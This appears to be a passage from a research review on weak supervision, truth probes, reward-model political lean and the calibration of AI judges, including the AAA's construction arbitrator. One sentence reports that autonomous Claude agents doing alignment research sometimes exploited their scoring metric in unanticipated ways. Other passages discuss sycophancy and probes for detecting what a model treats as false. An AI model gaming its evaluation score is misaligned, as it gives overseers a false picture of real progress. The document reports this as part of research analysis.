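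Later work has found further limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models with weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when the test questions differ from the training questions. It proposes teaching the strong model when to trust its teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies what happens to the gains from weak supervision in models that predict people's preferences when those preferences shift.

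Anthropic has also tried to automate this research. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working autonomously, beat a human team at closing the gap between weak and strong supervision, but that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes the measure of this gap as a score from 0 to 1, which a program can optimise. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated.

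### Questions that are hard for models

Hase and colleagues mostly used human ideas of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from models' own answers. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and applied item response theory, which examiners use to grade school tests. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

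P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. The researchers then divided each benchmark into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

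Training helped most on questions about as hard as those used in training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group of questions improved on neighbouring groups but lost most of the benefit in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was wide enough, some models did worse than before training. Models trained on the hardest groups often didn't improve on easy questions either, so a high score on a very difficult benchmark doesn't guarantee competence on simpler questions.

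Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well models generalize from easy questions to hard ones, partly because those studies divided questions into only two or three levels. Hase and colleagues also used a different training method, mainly showing a few examples to a model with no prior instruction training, while Kordi and colleagues retrained every parameter of models that developers had already taught to answer questions. Easy examples may therefore have brought out less additional ability in those models.

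The new difficulty scores mostly correlated weakly with human ones. The strongest rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship) was 0.56, between difficulty for models and the length of the answer on one mathematics benchmark. Most of the others were close to zero, and some were negative. This is a problem for anyone who wants to grade settled questions by how many experts once dissented and extend the trend to contested ones, because the questions that divide experts may not be the ones that models find hard.

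### Training a truth detector

Developers could also look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity instead of relying on its written answers. When the model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that true statements get high totals and false ones get low totals. If a probe works, it might detect that a model treats a claim as false even when its written answer affirms the claim because the user favors it.

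*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests probes and prompting methods in conditions closer to real disputes. Some of the probes learned from easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other methods used no labels. The best known of these, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. Researchers give the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and look for weights that produce confident and opposite scores for the two versions.

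But changing an answer from "Yes" to "No" reverses its truth, and also whether a professor would agree with it and whether a conservative would. A method without labels can end up tracking any of these properties.

**Mathematics with a misleading hint.** The researchers took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers. They chose the professor's answer at random, so it carried no information. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks to one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense mostly lowered it by less than 2. The researchers hypothesize that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the model's activity, so methods are more likely to pick it up instead of truth.

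Someone who can't solve a problem is sensible to follow a professor's answer, and nothing in the prompt suggests that this professor is guessing. But a reader can check the solutions to these school problems, and a detector that defers to authority is of little use on a contested question, where professors disagree.

**Political fact-checks.** The next test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes, each based on a direction along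 which the model's activity varied a lot.

Part of the explanation may be that the model used, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and lacks the facts to judge whether a politician quoted a budget figure correctly, although it can recognise the politics from the wording. Even so, when the model lacked the facts, the methods produced a political classification rather than neutral or random scores, and a user would have taken it for a judgement of accuracy.

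**An unknown share of true claims.** Some methods depend on what proportion of the claims is true, which nobody knows in a dispute. On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did significantly worse when all its training examples were correct than when half were. Surprisingly, it did about as well or better when all of them were incorrect. A user who couldn't label the examples wouldn't know how many were correct.

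**Claims with no right answer.** The last test used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political claims in the middle.

They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics problems. This would be close to 100% if a method gave all the political claims the same middling score, and 50% if it scored both kinds of claim the same way. Every method without access to the correct labels was below 60%, although some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If the average score is the same for both kinds of claim, 60% means the political scores are about 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. The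 methods were therefore about as confident that a political value was true or false as they were about the mathematics.

This is unsurprising in one respect, because contrast-consistent search explicitly rewards confident scores. A probe trained on labelled examples, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did much better. Its task was unrealistically easy, though, because political claims look nothing like worked mathematics problems. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some methods simply separated the two sources, and that real contested claims would be harder to distinguish from factual ones.

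They also tried combining easy labelled examples with label-free training, and averaging many probes, but neither solved the problems reliably. They left some approaches untested, including the methods of Burns and colleagues and any that retrain the whole model. They could see these faults only because they had labels, and their main warning is that where no labels exist, a method's failure "may remain silent" until it does serious damage.

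### How far a truth probe reaches

A probe that works on simple facts might fail on more complicated tasks, even ones that aren't political. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on tasks that needed more steps. They scored each probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

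In the model's later layers, a probe trained on single facts still worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts. It failed on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a somewhat harder task, statements about two cities, still scored only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained directly on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on the easier task couldn't extract it. Performance also declined in arithmetic, where a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three.

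Small changes in wording also affected the probes. In early layers, the probe for simple facts scored nearly every negated statement backwards, rating true ones as false. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed which pattern of activity the probe learned. The researchers note that harder statements were also longer, which might have affected the results, and that they examined activity only at the end of each statement.

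*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported more favourable results. Probes trained only on simple statements worked well on logical variations and short question answering. But most disputes are more like the tasks on which probes fail. To judge how COVID-19 began, a model has to combine dozens of uncertain facts, and Poulis and colleagues found that probes had trouble with counting more than two cities.

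In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested most directly whether probes trained on settled questions also work on contested ones. They collected 9,192 uncontroversial statements on Wikipedia topics, such as the genre of a Stanley Kubrick film, and 8,000 clearly acceptable or unacceptable actions. Probes trained on most of each set correctly classified 94% to 99% of the remaining statements as true or false, and about 99% of the remaining actions as acceptable or unacceptable. They then applied the same probes to 360 controversial claims, about subjects such as election fraud and the COVID-19 pandemic, and to 300 controversial actions. They also either told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, or gave it no instruction.

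The probes' accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high whichever role the model played, except for one probe, which fell from 97% to 88%. On controversial statements, the results depended on the role. For claims that liberals tend to accept, one probe gave a typical probability of being true of 86% without a role, 98% when the model played a liberal, and below 50% when it played a conservative. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the typical probability of being acceptable ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal role and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

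The probe may measure whether the person the model is imitating would accept the statement, which would explain these results. Liberals and conservatives agree about Kubrick films, so on settled questions this gives the same results as measuring truth, and the probe can score 99%. The results differ only on controversial questions, which the training data left out.

The experiment leaves open whether models have a sense of truth independent of their role. The small model that the researchers studied most closely rarely denied climate change even when it played a conservative, so strong evidence still limited what it would say. Another model guessed which side would endorse each statement, and some of its guesses may be wrong. But without any role, the probes mostly favoured liberal positions, as the model's own answers did, so on these questions a probe gives little independent evidence about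 whether the model is right.

### Rewarding facts and getting politics

The experiments with probes leave the model unchanged, but developers also use reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that training can push it towards high-scoring ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested how learning only to prefer truth affects a reward model's politics. They trained models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false answers, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The resulting 12 kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

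In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on labour unions and also present on energy and climate, but the models preferred the right-leaning position on taxation and the death penalty.

There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The training items were slanted.** Fulay and colleagues searched the truthfulness data for political content and found it in about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others. They removed it and the lean remained, so obvious slant in the training data can't be the main cause. The slant could also be in the test, since another language model wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more appealing.
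- **The models learned a style.** If false answers and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to dislike the word. To check, the researchers trained a very simple model that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It leaned the same way as the larger models after training on the everyday facts, but showed no clear relationship to them on the other three sets.
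- **Facts and politics go together in what the models had already read.** If people who write accurately about science also tend to write in favour of unions, a model pushed towards the first may move towards the second. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may pick up politicised associations of this kind before the truthfulness training, but they didn't test it.

Later studies bear on these explanations only indirectly. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' answers to a German voting questionnaire with the parties' positions, and also found the strongest left lean in larger models. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that newer measurements confirm the lean but show that earlier tests exaggerated it, and that small changes in question format shift it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned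 Language Models* (2025) argues that any alignment with human values produces the lean, which would make truthfulness data only one possible cause.

Flattery may also explain some of chatbots' political answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chatbots gave more right-leaning answers when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Flattery can't easily explain Fulay and colleagues' earlier result, because their reward models scored statements with no person asking. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train reward models on facts again while changing one factor at a time, for example by using text in which accuracy and political leaning are unrelated.

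The reward models' political lean doesn't show that they were wrong, since some political statements rest on facts and one side can be right about them. But a set of science questions contains no argument for or against labour unions, so training on it changed the models' scores on that dispute without providing any relevant evidence.

### Would the strongest models do better?

All these failures arise when a model can answer settled questions correctly without distinguishing truth from something that usually accompanies it. On the training questions, the true answer may also be the one that an expert endorses, that both parties accept, or that appears in the most familiar style. A model or probe can learn any of these features instead of truth and score equally well until it is tested on questions where the true answer lacks that feature.

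Most of the models in these experiments were small. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Fulay and colleagues trained models with at most 6.9 billion, and Kordi and colleagues trained models with up to 14 billion. The largest models used by Hase, Canavan, Kozlowski and their colleagues had about 70 billion. Small models know fewer facts, so a misleading cue can sway them more easily, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found consistent signs of truth only in the more capable models it examined. Canavan and colleagues also used models without the later training that developers use to reduce flattery, and had them answer immediately, whereas a model that first works through a school mathematics problem has less need to copy a professor's answer.

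Larger models aren't better in every way, though. Fulay and colleagues found a stronger political lean in larger models, as did Exler and colleagues. Playing a liberal or a conservative had a similar effect on all eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues studied, which ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples helped a 7-billion-parameter model with harder questions about as much as it helped a model ten times the size.

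Outside researchers can't easily settle the matter, because a probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually give outsiders for their best models. The companies could run the tests themselves, using the data and code that Canavan and colleagues have published. A developer could check whether a probe on its newest model still follows the politics of a PolitiFact statement when the prompt asks whether the statement is accurate.

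## How are AI judges and arbitrators calibrated against decided cases?

Instead of retraining a model, an organisation can take it as it is, measure its mistakes on cases that people have already decided, and allow for those mistakes when it judges new ones. For an AI judge, this kind of calibration has five steps:

1. Collect decided cases that the AI has not seen.
2. Have the AI judge them.
3. Measure how often it finds for each side when it should.
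4. Work out a correction from those rates.
5. Let the AI judge new cases, and apply the correction.

The last step relies on the transfer assumption, because the error rates come from decided cases and the new cases are undecided.

### Correcting an AI judge's totals

Suppose an AI judge rules on claims that customers bring against a company, and each claim simply succeeds or fails. The AI's sensitivity is the share of deserving claims that it upholds, and its specificity is the share of undeserving claims that it rejects. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it upholds 90% of the deserving claims and, by mistake, 20% of the others. The share of claims it upholds is therefore a mixture:

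observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate from an imperfect screening test how many people have a disease:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the AI upholds 50% of the new claims, the true share is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.3 / 0.7, which is about 43%. But if the new claims are harder to judge than the decided ones, the AI's sensitivity on them might be only 0.7 and its specificity 0.6. It could still uphold 50% of them, but the true share would then be 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%.

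| | Rates from decided cases | Possible rates on disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Claims the AI upholds | 50% | 50% |
| Claims that deserve to succeed | 43% | 33% |
| Upheld claims that deserved to succeed | 77% | 47% |
| Rejected claims that deserved to fail | 91% | 80% |

The formula corrects the total, not the individual verdicts. This is enough for a regulator who wants to know how often a company is at fault, but it doesn't help a customer who has lost or a company that has to pay. With the lower rates, more than half of the customers who won should have lost.

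The formula can occasionally reveal that the rates measured on decided cases don't hold for new claims. An AI with those rates should uphold at least 20% of claims even if none is deserving. If it upholds only 15%, the formula returns a negative share of deserving claims, and unless the sample is small, the measured rates can't be right for the new claims. An observed share of 50% can't reveal this problem, because it is compatible with any judge that does better than a coin toss on both deserving and undeserving claims.

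Statistical margins don't account for this error either. If the rates came from 100 deserving and 100 undeserving claims, and the AI then judged 1,000 new ones, the margin around 43% would be about 9 points each way. More cases would narrow the margin around 43% even if the true figure were 33%.

### Reusing error rates

Developers often use AI judges to mark other models' answers. To correct the marks for each model, they need people to label some of that model's answers, which is expensive. Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them is cheaper, and it works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens if the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer.

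Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judge the answers. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, so Fiedler could compare several ways of estimating this difference from the judges' verdicts. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% confidence intervals for the corrected estimates.

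| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Known labels for each model, plus the judge's verdicts (PPI++) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

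The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made this worse while making the result look confident. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge no better than chance has a J of 0. For the two judges, J was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. Because the correction formula divides by J, errors in the measured rates grow as J shrinks. Dividing by 0.7 multiplies an error by about 1.4, while dividing by 0.09 multiplies it by about 11.

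Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but a shared correction can be wrong even when the J values are similar. On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and each judge's J values for them were close enough that chance could explain the gap. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The study covers only a few subjects from one benchmark, so it shows that reuse can fail but not how often.

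PPI++ performed best. It estimates from the known labels for the model under test and uses the AI judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives its verdicts almost no weight. Contested questions have no such labels, so nobody can apply PPI++ or compute J for them. Fiedler also changed only who wrote the answers, while the questions came from the same subject and each answer was either right or wrong. Moving from decided cases to disputed ones is probably a bigger change.

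A panel of AI judges has the same weakness, and can even make it worse. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared two ways of combining judges when some cases have known answers, either keeping only the most accurate judges or keeping them all and learning how much weight each deserves. The full panel usually gave more reliable probabilities, partly because weak judges' disagreements helped to identify uncertain cases. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the system can learn to reverse its verdicts. But a judge might do badly on decided cases because it tends to reject the conventional answer. If it were right 60% of the time on disputed cases, reversing its verdicts would make it right only 40% of the time.

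### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

If new cases differ from the decided ones in observable ways, a tester can adjust for the difference. When there are only a few types of question, the earlier formula does this by weighting accuracy on each type by how common that type is. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for more complicated material, such as chatbot conversations. The aim is to estimate how a system's eventual users would rate its replies, but the available ratings come from online workers, who may be younger and more educated than the users and may skip the most sensitive replies.

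Their method uses two statistical models. One predicts the rating a case would get. The other gives each rated case a weight, which is larger if cases like it are rare in the test but common in use. The estimate is

average prediction for the new cases + weighted average of (actual − predicted) for the rated cases

The second part corrects the first. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be good.

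Suppose a tester wants to know what share of new claims deserve to succeed. Of the decided claims, 80% were simple and 20% complex, but only 20% of the new claims are simple and 80% are complex. Half of simple claims and 30% of complex claims deserve to succeed, so the true share for the new claims is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 34%.

- **Bad predictions, good weights.** The first model predicts 50% for every claim. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for simple claims and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for complex ones. The predictions are right on average for simple claims and 20 points too high for complex ones, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−20) = −16 points. The estimate is 50 − 16 = 34%.
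- **Good predictions, bad weights.** The first model predicts 50% and 30% correctly, which gives 34% for the new claims. Its errors average zero within each type, so the wrong weights do no harm.
- **Both bad.** The first model predicts 50% for everything and every claim gets a weight of 1. The correction is only −4 points, and the estimate is 46%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, some of it built from real ratings. Its confidence intervals stayed reliable under larger differences between test and use than those of rival methods. To improve the predictions, they also used ratings from an AI judge told to answer as a person with particular traits, such as a certain age or education. The result can still be reliable when these ratings are poor, provided that the weights are good.

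The method applies the transfer assumption to cases with the same recorded features. It assumes that such cases get the same ratings on average in the test and in use, which Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". In the example, if 55% of the new complex claims deserved to succeed instead of 30%, the true overall share would be 54%, but the method would still estimate 34%, however good both models were. Like the earlier formula, the method also requires every type of new case to occur among the decided ones.

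The method estimates an average of people's ratings. That is the right target for someone who wants to know whether older users find a chatbot's replies offensive, but the average opinion about how COVID-19 began could be wrong.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties let a neutral person decide their dispute. The decision is called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit provider, released an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously deployed an AI tool that generates awards.

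The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Both parties must agree to use it. They submit their documents and check the AI's summary of their claims. The AI then analyses each issue and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis, changes whatever seems wrong, and signs the award. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to the Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

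The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles only two-party disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits complex or subjective cases. This restriction is sensible because error rates can change, and a record on old awards is a better guide to new cases the more closely they resemble the old ones. But good results on these disputes would be little evidence of how the system would perform on those the Association has left out.

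The human signature is partly a legal requirement. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that current US federal arbitration law doesn't allow courts to enforce an award that an AI made without human involvement. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that California has moved closer to becoming the first state to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

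The American Arbitration Association has published much more about speed and cost than about accuracy. In its launch announcement, it promised to benchmark the drafts to keep them in line with expert judgement. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) adds that the narrow scope had allowed the Association to "test and validate the system's accuracy". Neither gives the results. The product page and the published answers report that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The published answers came out before the system was available, so these figures must have come from testing rather than live disputes. In *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, McKinsey, which helped to build the system, asked the Association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, about its impact, and she also talked about speed, cost and capacity.

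The closest thing to an accuracy figure appears in Feiner's article for The Verge, *All rise for JudgeGPT*. The Association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with another human arbitrator as with the AI. This comparison is fair because two competent arbitrators often reach different results. But the AI could disagree no more often than a human and still make worse mistakes. Suppose two arbitrators decide the same 100 cases separately and disagree on 15, all of them close. An AI might also disagree with the first arbitrator on 15, but ten of those might be easy cases in which it misread the contract.

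It also matters whether the arbitrators had seen the AI's draft. People who start from a finished draft may accept conclusions that they wouldn't have reached alone, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI any better. *The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary on the American Arbitration Association's site, acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts, but its writer prefers to believe that they will be especially vigilant because they know they are in an experiment. Researchers could settle this by having arbitrators decide a set of cases without seeing the AI's drafts, then comparing the results. One mediator who commented on the site of ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association of dispute professionals, wanted to see that kind of comparison on a large number of cases before considering recommending the system to a client.

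In *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, the law firm Hahn Loeser asks which awards the system learned from and who won those cases. Disputes that reach an award differ from those that the parties settle privately, so an AI trained on awards will have learned whatever that selection favours. The Association would also have to set some awards aside for testing, because it can't fairly test the system on awards used in training. If it set aside 150 and the claimant had lost 45 of them, a measured specificity of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points each way.

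The American Arbitration Association's AI may soon influence which disputes get decided. In March 2026 the Association announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to give one party a simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A contractor who sees a simulated loss may drop the claim. No arbitrator would then hear the case, so if the simulation was wrong, the mistake would not appear in the record used to check the system.

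### Following the law and judging well

Legal experiments show how much an AI judge's score can depend on the choice of answer key. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or did not. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked.

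GPT-4o judged better than the human judges if the verdicts are scored against the law as written in past cases, but worse if the same verdicts are scored against what experienced judges actually do. Norton, a bankruptcy judge writing about the experiment, quotes the paper's view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. The paper also argues that an AI that decides like a student must be a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals.

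This argument assumes that professionals judge better than students wherever the two differ. Their experience may well make them better judges in general, but a biased judge would also give a likeable defendant a better outcome. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reproduces the newspaper's comment that the result reveals either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it measures what influenced the judges, not whether it should have.

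In a second experiment, the same two researchers used a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. GPT-5 gave the legally correct result in 100% of the scenarios, compared with 52% for federal judges. This is strong evidence that the model can apply a legal rule to facts more reliably than busy judges do in an experiment, which matters a great deal to litigants whose cases depend on a clear rule.

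A high score isn't evidence of good judgement where the law gives no single answer, because the scoring requires a legally correct result. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, as did the earlier study they were repeating. They acknowledge that this may be unfair when the law is a standard instead of a rule. Under a rule, the law that applies might be that of the place of the accident, whereas under a standard it might be that of the state with the strongest connection to the dispute, which leaves the judge some discretion. A judge who departs from the usual reading of a standard may be using that discretion. The judges' score of 52% therefore probably combines real mistakes with defensible decisions. An AI that never used its discretion would score 100%, which wouldn't show whether it could use discretion well.

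In a lecture at the University of Chicago in April 2026, Posner described AI as a "formalist" that simply follows the law. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports his explanation that models learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions. Those opinions give formal reasons but omit much of what moves judges in practice. A decided case used for calibration has the same gap, since the justification it records may not be the judge's actual reason for the outcome.

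In the same lecture, Posner said that in close cases he would still rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it" than leave the choice to a language model. If a case could go either way, accuracy is no reason to prefer a person to a machine, so his point must be about accountability. There is also a statistical reason to agree with him. If 1,000 judges each decide one evenly balanced case between a customer and a company, their leanings will partly cancel out, and each side might win about 500. If one model decides all 1,000, even a slight lean could send most of them the same way. Calibrating the model on clear cases would not reveal that lean, because the evidence in a clear case outweighs it.

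### Verdicts that change with the wording or the version

An AI judge's error rate is measured under particular conditions, including the wording of the question. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Feiner reports that Newsom found the dictionary definitions unsatisfying and asked two chatbots. ChatGPT said yes, and Google's chatbot listed the conditions under which it would count. Newsom thought judges could use such answers as one piece of evidence about the ordinary meaning of words. He later admitted he was "spooked" when the same question produced subtly different answers, but he concluded that the way people speak varies similarly.

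In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues found that variation in models' answers was not a reliable guide to how far people differ. They asked models whether legal wording covered particular situations, and changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's, which varied by model and format. Sensitivity and specificity measured with one format may therefore not hold for another. A change of format probably won't alter a model's answer in a clear case, so this instability should matter most in disputed cases.

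Updating the model can also change verdicts. In a study of 99 customer disputes decided by three models, successive versions agreed on 88, and ten of the eleven changes favoured the company. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, at least ten of eleven would favour the company about 0.6% of the time. The study is small and its authors have a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent replication would be useful.

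Such a shift might barely change an accuracy score. Suppose the old version was right on five of the eleven disputes and the new one on six. The new version would then be about one point more accurate over the 99 disputes, and a developer might reasonably release it. But the company would win nine more disputes, raising its win rate by about nine points. Testers can find such shifts without an answer key by running both versions on the same disputes and counting how often each side wins, though they would still not know which version was fairer.

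In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, a product manager at a legal technology company, argues that choosing a model for legal work means choosing among competing philosophies of contract. Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI to help decide their disputes should consider naming a "model of record" in advance. This would prevent a company from switching to a more favourable version after a dispute begins, but the company usually writes the contract and could still pick the most favourable model at the start.

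### Agreement with earlier deciders

All these methods score an AI against decisions that people made, so they measure agreement with those people. Agreement is close to correctness when the people were nearly always right. McCormack, who once ran a legal clinic for people claiming wrongful conviction, says that DNA exonerations imply an error in 3% to 5% of cases. If 5% of the verdicts used for scoring are wrong, an AI that copies every verdict scores 100% and an AI that is always right scores 95%, so a developer who picks the higher score picks the AI that repeats the errors.

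An AI can score low on close cases even if it judges well. Suppose that 60% of arbitrators would find for the builder in a certain kind of dispute, and the answer key records one arbitrator's decision for each dispute. An AI that always sided with the majority would match 60% of these awards, and no system that saw only the documents could expect to match more. To tell whether a low score comes from bad judgement or close cases, testers would need several arbitrators to decide each case independently.

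Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable in principle, even if it could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, because its prediction would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reasonably accept such a judge for cases like the decided ones, where the correlations have already proved reliable. They have less reason to accept it for a new kind of case, because correlations can fail when the subject changes, whereas a judge who understands the reason for a rule can ask whether that reason still applies.

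Defenders of AI judges can accept that matching past decisions isn't the same as being right, but argue that consistency is valuable in itself. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, McCormack argues that the law should be more predictable in most cases, so that people can plan their business around what the rule will be and how courts will enforce it, and fewer end up in disputes. Two builders with identical contracts and identical delays shouldn't get different results because they drew different arbitrators. On this view, an AI that reproduces the usual award serves part of a legal system's purpose, even if that award isn't the best one.

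The argument is strongest for commercial parties who negotiate their own contracts. If a builder knows that arbitrators always read a certain clause against builders, the builder can ask for a different clause or charge more, so even a bad rule does limited harm once everyone can predict it. A customer who accepts a phone company's standard terms can't do this, so a judge that reliably favours the company is worse for them than an unpredictable one.

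McCormack limits the claim of consistency to cases where a rule exists and courts have already interpreted it. She says the outcome can't be deterministic when a court interprets a new statute for the first time, and that the same is true of modern questions about old statutes and constitutions, which society has entrusted judges to answer.

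## What do questions that were once open and are now settled show?

Old verdicts and textbook answers share a weakness as tests, because the AI may have seen them in training. Testers can avoid this by picking a past date, finding a question that was open then, giving the AI only the evidence available at that date, and scoring its answer against what people found out later.

Questions that were once open and are now settled resemble contested questions more closely than ordinary benchmarks do. The AI can't repeat the agreed answer, because there wasn't one, and its evidence is as patchy as the experts' was. The test is informative only if questions that were eventually answered resemble those that never will be, and if the AI hasn't read the outcome. Researchers try to ensure it hasn't by choosing questions answered after the model's training data ended, asking about events that haven't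 happened yet, or training a model only on old text.

### Predicting scientific results

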